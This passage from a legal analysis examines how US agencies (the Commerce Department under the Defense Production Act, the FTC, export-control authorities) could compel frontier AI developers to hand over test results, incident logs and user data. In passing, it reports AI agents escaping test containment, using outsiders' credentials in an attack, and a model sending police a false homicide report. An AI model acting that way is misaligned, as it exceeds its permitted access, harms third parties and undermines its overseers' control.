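- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail or do harm, along with what the company had done in response;
- other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security.

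BIS asked for a lot, but much less than the four example demands combined. It asked who held the weights but didn't request a copy, and it asked nothing about users' conversations. It asked for test results but left open whether it would want the transcripts behind them. BIS estimated that at most 15 companies were above the thresholds and that all the companies together would spend 5,000 hours a year on their answers. If there were 15, each would have spent about 330 hours a year, or roughly two months of one employee's time. That could be enough time for written answers and tables of scores, but not for searching and redacting millions of pages of logs.

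The rule appears never to have become final. On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order, including the instruction that the rule was meant to carry out. No court ruled on the order's reporting duty, the survey or the proposed rule. No one had sued when the Institute for Law & AI published its analysis, before the rule was proposed. The companies that received the survey may have preferred answering it to a public fight with the government over safety testing.

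The revocation did not change section 705. Another president could sign a similar order, and people would again argue over its legality under the same text.

### From tanks to red-team results

BIS had to explain why a statute about military production entitled it to the results of safety tests on commercial AI models. Its argument in the Federal Register notice went roughly as follows:

1. Manufacturers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cyber-security software already use AI models.
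2. Dual-use foundation models could make these products much better, and other countries are adopting them, so American defence suppliers must be able to do the same.
3. The government must therefore be ready to make sure that such models are available, which requires knowing who is building them.
4. An unreliable model in a weapon could kill people, so the government needs to know how developers train and test their models.
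5. An enemy might disable or manipulate a model, so the government also needs to know how well developers protect them.
6. Enemies might use the models themselves, for example to develop weapons, so the government needs to know which dangerous capabilities developers have found.

The evidence for the first step was weak. BIS cited an autonomous target drone, sensors and security software, relying mostly on manufacturers' announcements, and none of these products was obviously built on a frontier model. The government could offer stronger evidence now, since the American military has used Anthropic's models directly. The second step was a prediction, and judges seldom overrule the executive's predictions about defence. BIS could also cite a passage in the Act that links the international competitiveness of American industry to national defence.

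The third step is the most secure, because it describes an ordinary industrial survey. A president who can subsidise missing production under Title III needs to know what is missing. Even if a court upheld nothing else, it would probably uphold questions about which companies were training large models and what computers they had.

The government could also reasonably want to know about a model's reliability and security, including whether it would fail under pressure, before a contractor built it into an aircraft. A developer might answer that a customer can ask for this information in a contract, and that the rule applied to every large training run, even by a company with no interest in defence work. But the government surveys an industry to compare suppliers before choosing one. That seems a good enough reason to ask about reliability, though perhaps not to ask for every test ever run.

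The sixth step treats the model as a threat the military might face, rather than as something it might need. BIS wanted the results of tests on whether a model could help people without state backing to build biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence events, or copy itself. These results reveal little about how the model would perform in military equipment such as a tank. BIS argued that the Act still covered them because they would show whether the government needed to invest in the defence industry to counter the danger.

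This argument has some merit, because if a new model makes it much easier to break into computer networks, the government may have to pay for better defences and would want to know before the model's release. The Act's definition of national defence covers homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure as well as military production. But almost any dangerous product could prompt defensive spending, so the same reasoning would let BIS demand internal tests from companies that sell drones, synthetic DNA or industrial chemicals. A judge would want to know the limits of that reasoning. BIS would have a better chance of persuading the judge if it named the programme that the information would support, such as a fund for repairing vulnerable government software, and asked only questions relevant to it.

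The demand for evaluations depends heavily on this last step. A court could accept the first five steps and still refuse to order a company to hand over its biological-weapons tests.

### Objections to using section 705 on AI

Republican politicians, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbyists attacked the executive order soon after Biden signed it. Critics complained that the Act concerns production, not restriction, and that AI did not present a national emergency. The Institute for Law & AI called both arguments "legally dubious", and it was probably right. A company that reports its test results can still produce whatever it likes, so the first complaint would be stronger against a licensing scheme. Section 705 doesn't require an emergency, and the industry studies that Congress mentioned in 2003 are a peacetime activity.

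In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) made a more careful argument from the Act's structure when considering reports that the Trump administration might make developers submit new models for review before release. In their view, Titles I and III contain the Act's real powers, while Title VII is a "potpourri" of provisions that help officials administer it. They saw the information power as a way to find weak points in supply chains, and argued that using it to govern frontier models would give a minor provision a role Congress never intended.

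The objection is a serious one in American courts, particularly under the major questions doctrine, because judges are suspicious of agencies that claim large powers from minor provisions. But Ball and Frazier mainly objected to forcing developers to disclose a model so that officials could vet it. They accepted that section 705 lets the government take testimony and inspect a company's books, records and properties. Logs and test results are records, so their argument is stronger against a demand for weights, or a rule that no model may be released until officials have examined it, than against a request for existing files.

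Past practice may be a bigger problem for the government, because earlier surveys under section 705 were mostly one-time efforts. For example, the survey of the supply chains behind communications technology ended with a report in February 2022, and BIS had last assessed the American AI industry in 1994, according to the Institute for Law & AI. A quarterly reporting duty with no fixed end was new, and a court could count that against the government, as in *Learning Resources* and *West Virginia*.

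The government has a decent reply in the wording of section 705, which lets the President require "reports", in the plural, and act by regulation, the usual way to impose a lasting rule. A duty to keep records is also continuing by nature. Congress could hardly have written these words in 1950 with only one-off questionnaires in mind, and BIS would not have lost any of its power by leaving it unused for decades. But the preconditions refer to "the investigation, inspection, or inquiry to be made", which suggests a particular exercise with a beginning and an end. Quarterly reports on fixed topics are probably consistent with that phrase, but an unlimited flow of data would be much harder to reconcile with it.

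Critics can also cite President George H. W. Bush, who said when Congress renewed the Act in 1992 that using section 705 in peacetime to collect data on the industrial base would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people who own and work in American businesses. The Institute noted that the remark is not binding, but took it as a sign that Biden's peacetime use of the power was unusual. The remark has since lost most of its value to critics, because in 2003 Congress expressly authorised the kind of study Bush objected to. It might still help a company resist a demand more intrusive than a study.

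In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complained that presidents of both parties had turned a wartime measure into a general tool of economic policy under an "ever-expanding" idea of national defence. Because section 705 lets the government obtain information to administer the Act, its reach grows whenever the Act's does. If the government may subsidise oil refineries and solar panels as defence projects, it may also question the companies that build them. A court might decide that the expansion had gone too far and refuse to extend it to AI, but it would have to explain why Congress kept renewing the Act after each earlier expansion.

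### The threat to use Title I against Anthropic

Section 705 is easy to confuse with another power in the same Act that came up in a dispute in February 2026. Anthropic's terms did not let the Defense Department use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted the models available for all lawful uses and threatened to invoke the Act if the company refused. Anthropic refused, and the government designated it a supply-chain risk instead of invoking the Act.

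Hegseth's threat concerned Title I, which lets the government require a company to accept and prioritise its contracts. He wanted to use Anthropic's model on the government's terms, which would not have given him the company's logs or test results. Supplying a product and disclosing records are separate obligations, so a court ruling upholding a Title I order would have decided little about section 705.

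The episode could still affect a later dispute over records. After the head of the Defense Department treated a frontier model as important enough to requisition, a developer would have trouble arguing that such models have nothing to do with military supply. But a company that had seen officials threaten to use the Act would also have more reason to suspect that a demand for its records was meant to pressure it. A judge asked to enforce the demand might then examine its stated purpose more closely.

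### Whether the power is still in force

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. The last long renewal ran for six years, to September 2025. Congress has used shorter extensions since, and by the summer of 2026 the Act was due to expire on September 30. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft dated August 2, would have moved that date to December 11. According to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026), Trump signed a temporary funding law in early September that extended several expiring authorities, including those for defence production. That law funds the government until December 11 at the latest, so the Act's new expiry date is almost certainly December 11, as in the draft.

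The administration has treated the Act as in force. On October 22, Trump invoked it to expand the country's petroleum capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026). Section 705 is therefore available in November 2026, but perhaps only for a few more weeks.

A longer renewal is pending in the House of Representatives. H.R. 7688 would extend the Act to September 30, 2031, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The House Committee on Financial Services approved the bill 41–0 in April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate. H.R. 7688 would widen the definition of national defence, mainly to cover more public health events. It would also let officials other than the president collect information on various subjects, including agencies' own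 strategies for using the Act.

The bill would narrow Title I. A president could make companies prioritise government contracts only to deal with a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. Had that been the law in February, Hegseth would have needed one of those declarations to carry out his threat against Anthropic.

H.R. 7688 will expire with the current Congress in early January unless both chambers pass it first. Congress could attach a renewal to the annual defence authorisation bill, as it did for the six-year renewal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. But Senate Democrats blocked debate on this year's defence bill in July, as MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reported, and on November 17 Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The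 National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain. Another short extension would keep section 705 in force but would be an awkward basis for a reporting system that companies have to plan around.

If Congress lets the Act lapse, the President may immediately lose his power to obtain information under section 705. The section grants that power while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter", which seems to extend it until late 2028. But a note in the U.S. Code lists section 705 itself among the provisions that terminate on the Act's expiry date, and it's hard to see how a clause in a terminated section can still confer a power.

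A government lawyer would argue against reading the termination date literally, because the two-year clause can only operate after the Act has expired and would otherwise be useless. The next section of the Act similarly preserves lawsuits and prosecutions over conduct before the expiry date, although that section also terminates on that date. Congress evidently expected parts of Title VII to have some effect after their formal end.

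The company's lawyer would reply that the termination date is explicit and that Congress has repeatedly extended it. The lawyer would add that the two-year clause appears to be a leftover from 1950, when it made sense because officials might still have needed to investigate breaches of wartime controls after the controls ended.

These positions can be partly reconciled by reading the clause to let the government investigate, for two years after the termination date, whether somebody broke the Act while it was in force. This reading gives the clause an effect and respects the termination date. It would still do little for a new AI inquiry, because the information must be necessary or appropriate to enforcing or administering the Act, and little remains to administer once most of the Act has expired. An agency that sent its first demand to a developer after the lapse would have a very weak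 argument.

The government might do better to rely on 10 U.S.C. 4818, which is part of the permanent law on the armed forces and so doesn't expire with the Defense Production Act. It gives the President almost the same power in almost the same words. It covers information, reports, records, inspections and testimony from any person, and has the same two preconditions.

The main difference is again the purpose. Section 4818 serves the administration of its own chapter, which deals with planning for the defence industrial base. Questions about which companies can supply reliable models to the military suit that purpose, so the third, fourth and fifth steps of BIS's argument would carry over fairly well. Questions about what enemies might do with a model would be harder to fit. Section 4818 is therefore a reasonable substitute for an industrial survey, but an uncertain one for anything else.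 Biden's officials relied on Executive Order 13603, which delegates the President's powers under the Defense Production Act to the Commerce Department, but a president who wanted BIS to use section 4818 would probably have to delegate that power separately. No administration appears to have used section 4818 on an AI developer.

### How the four example demands would fare

The evaluation demand fits section 705 best. The 2024 rule would have required red-team results once a company's training run was large enough, whether or not the company had released the model. An agency could ask for the results for one unreleased model as part of a study of what frontier models can contribute to defence and what defences are needed against them. It would have to explain why CAISI's data were inadequate and persuade a judge that dangerous-capability tests belong in such a study. It would probably succeed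 for cyber and biological tests if it could name the defence work that depended on them. Demanding "all" results would be more ambitious, and a court might limit the demand to scores and summaries if the agency couldn't explain why it needed the full transcripts.

The wording of section 705 is ideal for the incident demand, because ten days of logs are existing records with a clear scope. The demand's purpose is doubtful, though, because section 705 is not a general power to investigate accidents. If officials wanted to find out whether OpenAI had been negligent or had broken a hacking law, they would be enforcing some other rule. They could argue instead that the military can't safely depend on a developer that loses control of its agents, and that the logs would show how this happened. That is a legitimate question about reliability, and the government would have a fair chance of winning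 with it, provided its own documents didn't show that it was looking for someone to punish. It would also have to consider whether another agency had already obtained the logs. California's attorney general has demanded records about the incident, and a state office might count as an "other responsible agency".

Three months of ordinary users' conversations would reveal very little about industrial capacity. BIS's proposed rule covered broad topics but did not ask for these conversations. An agency might justify a narrower request, such as one for figures on how often users tried to get help with weapons, or for records of accounts the company had already linked to a foreign military. A court would probably reject the demand for full conversations because it doesn't serve the statute's purpose, without needing to consider users' privacy.

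Under the continuous demand, the government could reasonably hope for periodic reports and a duty to keep logs, since section 705 mentions both. It has less reason to expect live access, because the list of powers doesn't include it, BIS has never used the section that way, and officials have to define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before they begin. A permanent connection is meant to let officials notice things they had not thought to ask about, so the more honestly an agency described that aim, the harder it would be to meet that last requirement.

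## The Federal Trade Commission's powers and the test of relevance

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US consumer-protection law and much of US competition law. Its founding statute, the Federal Trade Commission Act, bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in most industries and gives the agency two main ways to demand information. Both powers are permanent, unlike section 705 of the Defense Production Act, and the FTC has used both on frontier developers.

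### Reports for a study, evidence for an investigation

A section 6(b) order requires a company to file a report or answer specific questions in writing. Under the U.S. Code (2011), the FTC can send one to almost anyone whose business affects commerce, with exceptions such as banks. The U.S. Code's *15 USC 46* lists a company's business, conduct, practices and management among the subjects an order can cover. The FTC may require answers under oath, and it doesn't have to suspect anyone of breaking the law.

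This puts the FTC in a better position than the railway commission in *Harriman*, which had no clear power to compel testimony just to help it recommend new laws. Congress created the FTC six years after that decision and expressly authorized it to conduct general inquiries. The FTC can use section 6(b) to learn how AI companies test their models before anyone writes rules for them.

The FTC uses civil investigative demands, its form of subpoena, to investigate suspected unlawful conduct. Section 20 of the Act lets it demand existing documents, physical objects, written answers and oral testimony. The FTC needs only "reason to believe" that the recipient may have relevant material. The recipient doesn't have to be the suspect, so an investigation of OpenAI could include demands to Hugging Face or a cloud company. A commissioner must sign each demand, and it must state the conduct under investigation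 and the law that the conduct may have broken.

Neither instrument gives the FTC live access to a company's systems. The statute doesn't mention a standing connection to logs, visits to a data centre or running a model. Section 9 comes closest because, according to PolicyRisk, it gives FTC staff access to the "documentary evidence" of a company under investigation and a right to copy it, but Justice Holmes read this right narrowly in *American Tobacco*. Section 9 also contains an ordinary subpoena power, but the FTC's consumer-protection staff can't use it. They have to use civil investigative demands to investigate unfair or deceptive practices, according to a guide published by ANA (2025), an advertisers' association.

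Section 6(b) covers reports and answers but doesn't mention existing documents, which the FTC requests anyway. On October 28, 2026, it sent section 6(b) orders to nine companies about how they use personal data to set prices and pay. National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* reported that the FTC requested documents going back to 2023, including anything the companies' staff have typed into ChatGPT or Claude. A recipient could object that the section doesn't cover existing documents, though it might find negotiating a shorter list easier than going to court.

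### How a judge reviews a demand

The recipient of either kind of demand can negotiate with FTC staff and then petition the commissioners to limit or withdraw it. If the commissioners refuse, the recipient can still decline to comply, and the FTC must then seek a court order to enforce the demand, as other agencies must with their subpoenas. Section 6(b) orders also carry a penalty of several hundred dollars for each day of default after a formal notice, which would put little pressure on a frontier developer.

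A company normally has to wait for the government to act before it can argue its case in court. The Supreme Court established this in *Federal Trade Commission v. Claire Furnace* (1927), after the FTC ordered coal and steel companies to report their output, costs and prices every month. The FTC defended the orders partly by saying they would help it recommend legislation to Congress, according to the pleadings in vLex's *Federal Trade Commission v. Claire Furnace Co*. The Court held that the companies had sued too early, and it did not decide whether the orders were lawful.

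When a dispute reaches a judge, the law favours the agency. In *Oklahoma Press v. Walling* (1946), newspaper publishers refused to give the Labor Department records that would show whether they were obeying federal wage and hour law. They argued that the department first had to prove that the law covered them. The Supreme Court disagreed, because an agency often needs the records to find out whether a law applies. The Court also did not require probable cause, the level of suspicion police need for a search warrant.

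*United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) supplied the test that courts still use. The FTC had ordered salt producers to stop fixing prices and later demanded detailed reports on how they were complying. The producers refused, arguing among other things that section 6(b) was only for general economic surveys. The Supreme Court rejected that argument and asked three questions:

1. Is the inquiry within the agency's authority?
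2. Is the demand definite enough?
3. Is the information reasonably relevant to the inquiry?

Courts apply all three generously. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Ken Roberts* (2001), a seller of courses on commodity trading argued that only other agencies could regulate his industry. The appeals court enforced the FTC's demands because a judge should refuse enforcement on this ground only if the agency patently lacks jurisdiction.

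A company can also object that a demand is too burdensome, but courts seldom excuse it from complying because of cost alone. Under *Federal Trade Commission v. Texaco* (1977), the company has to show that the demand threatens to "unduly disrupt or seriously hinder" its normal operations. Judges may still narrow a demand or allow more time, and companies often get the same concessions from FTC staff without a hearing.

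Suppose the FTC issued the incident demand to OpenAI as a civil investigative demand. It could state that it was investigating whether OpenAI had misled customers about how it contains its models, or whether careless testing had unfairly injured outsiders. OpenAI could dispute both theories, but under *Oklahoma Press* the FTC could obtain the records before that dispute was resolved.

The ten days are definite, but "the agents involved" could mean only the agents that joined the attack or all those that used the message board. OpenAI's first selection of transcripts for METR showed how much a narrow search can miss. The FTC would do better to ask for the logs of every agent that used the board, which would leave OpenAI's staff less discretion over what to produce.

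A court would very probably enforce the demand for the logs. They are plainly relevant, because they would show what the agents did and which safeguards failed, and OpenAI would struggle to show an undue burden because it has already found many of the transcripts for METR. But the logs might not show what OpenAI knew. Logs from the ten days around the attack would not include the alert of June 27, so the FTC would need to ask separately for earlier alerts and staff messages.

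The FTC could then share the logs with federal and state law-enforcement agencies that agree to keep them confidential, so California's attorney general might obtain records from the FTC that OpenAI had not supplied directly. Documents that a company produces under a civil investigative demand are exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

### The FTC's inquiries into AI companies

The FTC first used section 6(b) on frontier developers to study competition, not dangerous capabilities. In January 2024, it sent orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. The FTC gave the companies 45 days to explain, among other things, why they had made the deals and what say the investors had over new products. It also asked what information they had given to other governments' inquiries into the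 same subjects.

A second study, begun in September 2025, came closer to safety testing. The FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to describe how their chatbots might harm children and teenagers. It asked how the companies "measure, test, and monitor" for harm before and after deployment, and how they use or share personal information from conversations. The study shows that the agency considers testing before release a proper subject for a section 6(b) order, but it doesn't establish that the FTC can ask about a model that isn't yet on the market, because these chatbots already were.

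The FTC said the study had no specific law-enforcement purpose, whereas its 2026 inquiry is an investigation. Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* on September 30 that an FTC official had confirmed the investigation. The FTC had opened it before the incident with OpenAI's rogue model, so that incident was not the original reason for it.

On October 14, the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) quotes an unnamed source who said each demand was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The source added that the FTC planned to question senior executives and to send demands to other organisations later. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands to CBS News, but the public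 account of their contents still depends on that one source. CBS News also said the planned testimony would be before Congress, which is probably a mistake, because section 20 brings witnesses before the FTC's own investigators.

The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26, the day the company's filing to go public appeared. A spokesperson told Curi (2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*) that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name them. By November 4, the FTC had set no public date for the testimony and announced no formal action against Anthropic or OpenAI, according to Infobae (2026, *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad*). Neither company appears to have challenged its demand in court, and OpenAI has promised to cooperate.

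The FTC Act largely exempts genuine nonprofits like METR from the ban on unfair and deceptive practices, so METR would be an odd target for an investigation. It could still be a useful witness, and section 20 covers "any person" with relevant material. METR's agreement with OpenAI wouldn't protect its notes from a valid demand, because a private contract can't override a subpoena. Developers might then show outside evaluators less, because the FTC could later ask for whatever the evaluators had kept. The FTC would lose little by going to the developers first, since they hold the original logs.

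### Can a failed test break consumer law?

The FTC can demand records before it proves a violation, but it needs a plausible theory of what the violation might be. Such a theory is simple to form if a company sells a dangerous chatbot, but harder if a model escapes from a test before anyone can buy it.

The better theory is deception. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Frontier developers publish detailed claims about how they test and contain their models, partly to reassure customers. If a company claims that it runs dangerous tests in isolation, but its logs record repeated escapes that it did not disclose, the claim may be deceptive. It wouldn't matter that the escaped model was never for sale, because the false claim would have been made to people who buy the company's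 existing products.

A deception case would need a discrepancy like the one California alleges, that OpenAI privately admitted to more losses of control than it had published. The FTC's requests for marketing materials and privacy policies also make sense if it is comparing public promises with internal records. It has brought many data security cases of this kind against companies that promised to protect customers' information and did not.

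OpenAI or Anthropic would probably answer that customers don't choose a chatbot based on how the company contains unreleased models. Someone who uses ChatGPT to plan a holiday may never have read a safety report. A bank that gives AI agents access to its systems is more likely to have read one, and the FTC can treat businesses as consumers. The wording also matters, because "we take safety seriously" is too vague to prove false, while "we test every model in an environment with no internet access" is a factual claim.

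The FTC could also argue that the testing itself was unfair. Since 1994, the Act has defined an unfair practice as one that causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they can't reasonably avoid and that wider benefits don't outweigh. The definition doesn't require a sale. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Neovi* (2010), an appeals court held a company liable for a website that let fraudsters create cheques on other people's bank accounts, although the victims weren't its customers. The people whose Hugging Face credentials the agents used were in a similar position, though OpenAI could argue that those who had left credentials exposed online might have avoided the harm.

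Unfairness works less well for other incidents. According to Infobae, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent Philadelphia police a false report of a homicide. This wasted officials' time and could have been dangerous, but a police department is not obviously a consumer. A model that escapes from one part of a company's network to another may have injured nobody. The FTC would have to show that the test was likely to cause substantial injury, which is difficult if the only evidence is accidents that caused no harm.

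The objection to both theories is that they turn consumer law into safety regulation. Almost any failure in a laboratory could injure somebody, and almost every company claims to be careful. The same reasoning would let the FTC oversee experiments by drug companies, carmakers and chemical manufacturers, even though Congress has given those industries their own regulators. A company could also invoke the major questions doctrine if the FTC tried to set general rules for testing models.

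Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, made a related argument in 2024, when as a commissioner he dissented from a case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He objected to treating a tool as unlawful because somebody might misuse it, and in December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against the company. A developer would certainly quote him. But Ferguson could distinguish the cases because Rytr concerned what customers might do with a product, whereas the 2026 incidents concern what developers' own systems did. According to Infobae, he told Reuters in September that reviews of the logs showed the systems following instructions and not acting on their own, which would make it easier to hold the companies responsible.

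Data-security cases partly support the FTC. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham* (2015), an appeals court let it sue a hotel group over security failures that exposed more than 600,000 customers' card details, although Congress had never passed a general law on corporate cyber-security. Three years later, in *LabMD v. Federal Trade Commission*, a different appeals court threw out an order that required a medical laboratory to overhaul its security, because the order set no clear standard. A developer might therefore be unable to block an FTC investigation into a failed test but still defeat an order to "test safely" in future.

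The objection about safety regulation would probably fail against a demand for records, because a request for logs sets no standard for testing and a judge applying *Ken Roberts* would ask only whether the FTC patently lacked authority. The FTC has at least one respectable theory for investigating a developer that made specific safety claims. A demand to a developer that made no such claims and injured no one would be much closer to the "fishing expeditions" that Holmes condemned.

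### Claims of retaliation

A company that loses on relevance and burden can still argue that the FTC violated the First Amendment by sending the demand to punish it for its speech. The leading example is *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), decided by the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit.

Media Matters, a left-leaning nonprofit, reported in 2023 that companies' advertisements were appearing beside antisemitic posts on X, Elon Musk's social network. In May 2025, the FTC sent it a 16-page demand for twenty kinds of information, including its editorial methods and its communications with similar groups. Media Matters sued a month later. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* records that a district judge blocked the demand in August, finding that the FTC had probably issued it in retaliation.

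To win such a claim, a plaintiff has to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the official response would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again, and that the speech caused the response. The FTC disputed only causation when it asked the appeals court to lift the injunction. The court refused by two votes to one. The majority pointed to the demand's breadth and to similar demands from two states, which judges had already blocked. It also cited Ferguson's hostile remarks about "progressives" and hostile remarks about Media Matters by people he later hired.

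The FTC had also left out the required statement of what conduct and law it was investigating. It had attached only a resolution authorising staff to investigate breaches of any law it enforces, and the majority doubted that this was enough. In November 2023 the FTC adopted a narrower ten-year resolution that lets staff send demands in investigations of AI products, but it would still be unwise to rely on that resolution without naming the suspected conduct in each demand.

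The court made an exception to *Claire Furnace* as well. Media Matters could challenge the demand before the FTC tried to enforce it, because the judge had found that the group was already losing partners and holding back stories. The majority emphasised that the facts were unusual and the ruling preliminary. Judge Justin Walker, dissenting, noted that the FTC had sent seventeen demands in the same investigation and that no decision-maker at the agency had made a public statement about Media Matters beforehand.

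The case ended without a final ruling. The FTC withdrew the demand in April 2026 and promised in a settlement not to send Media Matters a substantially similar one (Koenig 2026, *FTC Swears Off Media Matters' Boycott Probe, Forever*). A few days earlier, the Supreme Court had ruled for an anti-abortion pregnancy centre. Media Matters claimed that this decision would let recipients challenge a demand before enforcement (Dreid 2026, *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win*). The FTC also withdrew a subpoena to NewsGuard, which rates news sites, but in August it was still contesting that company's retaliation claim (Perlman 2026, *FTC Tells DC Circ. No Harm From Dropped NewsGuard Probe*).

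Anthropic could try a similar claim. It had fallen out publicly with the administration over military uses of its models, and it warned investors in its share filing to expect disproportionate scrutiny. But the FTC can point to real incidents, and it sent OpenAI a demand of similar length on the same day. Unless documents emerge that tie the investigation to Anthropic's public positions, the company would struggle to prove that its speech was the cause. To sue before enforcement, a developer would also need to show that the demand was already deterring it from speaking, and large companies with many lawyers are harder to intimidate than a small nonprofit.

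### The four demands under the FTC Act

For the incident demand, the FTC would do better with a civil investigative demand than a section 6(b) order, because it needs the original logs and a 6(b) order would produce OpenAI's written account of the intrusion. The main risk is that the FTC will describe the agents or state the suspected violation carelessly when drafting the demand.

The FTC can use a civil investigative demand for the evaluation demand if the developer has promised to test all its models for dangerous capabilities, or has described this model's results in public, because the FTC can then check whether those claims were true. Otherwise, section 6(b) is safer. An order under that section could require a sworn report on every test, the scores and what the company did about them, since these are part of its "practices". The company could reasonably object to handing over full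 transcripts under section 6(b). It could also argue that tests for biological weapons have nothing to do with consumers, but the section covers a business's conduct in general, and *Morton Salt* requires only reasonable relevance.

The demand for three months of conversations is definite and could be relevant, for example if the FTC suspected that a chatbot was encouraging teenagers to harm themselves. The difficulty is its breadth, because most of the conversations would have no connection with that suspicion. Collecting them all would resemble the demand in *American Tobacco* for every letter. A judge would be much more likely to enforce a request for a random sample without names, or for conversations that the company's filters had flagged. Section 6(b) is poorly suited to obtaining the conversations themselves, because the FTC uses it to require companies to report on their business.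 In its 2025 orders, the FTC asked how companies handled personal information from conversations, which fits that purpose. Users' rights and other privacy statutes could still block a demand that passed the *Morton Salt* test.

The FTC has no power to make the continuous demand in full. It could use section 6(b) to require regular reports, since the section mentions "annual" ones and the FTC was already asking for monthly figures in the case that became *Claire Furnace*. An order for a special report after each serious incident might also be lawful. In October, as Curi noted, a White House task force that Ferguson co-chairs told AI companies to report incidents immediately. Section 6(b) could give such an instruction a statutory basis for most of those companies. But the companies would write these reports themselves, whereas a live feed would let officials select the material.

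The FTC can get longer-lasting oversight after it accuses a company of breaking the law. Its settlements commonly last twenty years and may require the company to keep records, report on compliance and pay for regular outside assessments, as Facebook agreed to do in a privacy settlement. OpenAI or Anthropic might accept similar terms to end the present investigation. But the FTC would first need a case strong enough to make them settle, whereas the continuous demand would be made of companies that nobody suspects of a breach.

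## Export controls, emergency powers and access by agreement

Two American statutes on dealings with foreigners also give the government powers to obtain records. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers goods, software and technical knowledge that leave the country. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 covers transactions with a foreign element during a declared emergency. In June 2026, the Trump administration used the export statute to restrict two of Anthropic's models. Developers have since given the government access to new models by agreement, though how free they were to refuse is debatable.

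### Powers that follow a transaction

The enforcement section of the export statute, 50 U.S.C. 4820, lets the Commerce Department inspect and obtain records and other information from anyone subject to the statute. The department can also subpoena documents and witnesses, and carry out inspections before it grants an export licence. BIS, the bureau behind the 2024 survey of AI developers, does most of this work. Its record-keeping rules, in 15 CFR Part 762, require companies to keep contracts, letters, notes, accounts and negotiation records relating to an export for five years. Once BIS has asked for a record, the company may not destroy it without written permission.

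The emergency statute contains a similar power at 50 U.S.C. 1702(a)(2). The President can require anyone to keep a full record of a transaction the statute covers and to report on it under oath before, during or after it takes place. The President can then demand the papers supporting the report.

Both powers are ancillary, meaning they exist to help officials enforce the statute's main rules. Suppose a developer sends a copy of a model to a data centre in Norway. BIS can ask for the contract, the emails about it and a description of what the developer sent. It can't use the same power to find out how the developer tested another model that never left Virginia. BIS wouldn't have to prove an export had taken place before asking, since *Oklahoma Press* lets agencies demand records to find out whether a law applies. But it would need some reason to connect the records with an export.

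President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the emergency statute in this way. It relied on an emergency that President Obama had declared in 2015 over cyber-attacks from abroad, and it covered cloud companies that rent computers to foreigners. A rule that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 would have required those companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any deal with them that could produce a powerful model useful for cyber-attacks. According to the Institute for Law & AI, these requirements were much less controversial than the reporting duty under the Defense Production Act, perhaps because the foreign element was so plain.

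A demand for an American developer's files on its own American tests has no such foreign element. The government might point to the developer's foreign investors, because the Act covers property in which a foreign national has "any interest" and courts have read those words broadly in sanctions cases such as *Holy Land Foundation v. Ashcroft* (2003). But that case concerned a charity that the government accused of funding Hamas. A judge would have to read those words much more broadly to treat a company's training logs as foreign property because a foreign fund owned some of its shares. Ball and Frazier thought that using the Act to make American companies submit their models for review would stretch the law, and that courts would probably not allow it.

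### When a model leaves the country

Under the export regulations, sending an item out of the United States is an export, whether by ship or over the internet. Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the country is also an export, called a deemed export.

A company that copies its model weights to a server abroad is almost certainly exporting them, but it may not need a licence, because most exports don't require one. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. Weights that a developer has published for anyone to download generally fall outside the export regulations.

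Export controls are harder to apply to customers abroad who use a model through a website, because they send and receive text while the model stays where it is. In 2009, BIS advised that providing computing capacity over the internet was a service and not in itself an export. In a Reuters report carried by the Miami Herald, experts said that export rules don't control remote access and questioned whether the Commerce Department could restrict it.

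The best reply is that a model's answers might be exports even if access to the model is not. Lawfare pointed out that the regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some hacking tools are controlled items. If a model explains to someone in another country how to build such a tool, the explanation is arguably an export of controlled technology. That would justify blocking certain answers, but it is a weaker reason for denying all foreigners access to the model, including those who use it for unrelated tasks.

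This dispute also determines which records BIS can see. The record-keeping rules cover all exports, including those that need no licence. If every foreign customer's session were an export, a developer would have to keep records of each session for five years and produce them on request. A judge might hesitate to read rules written for shipments that broadly.

### The June order against Anthropic

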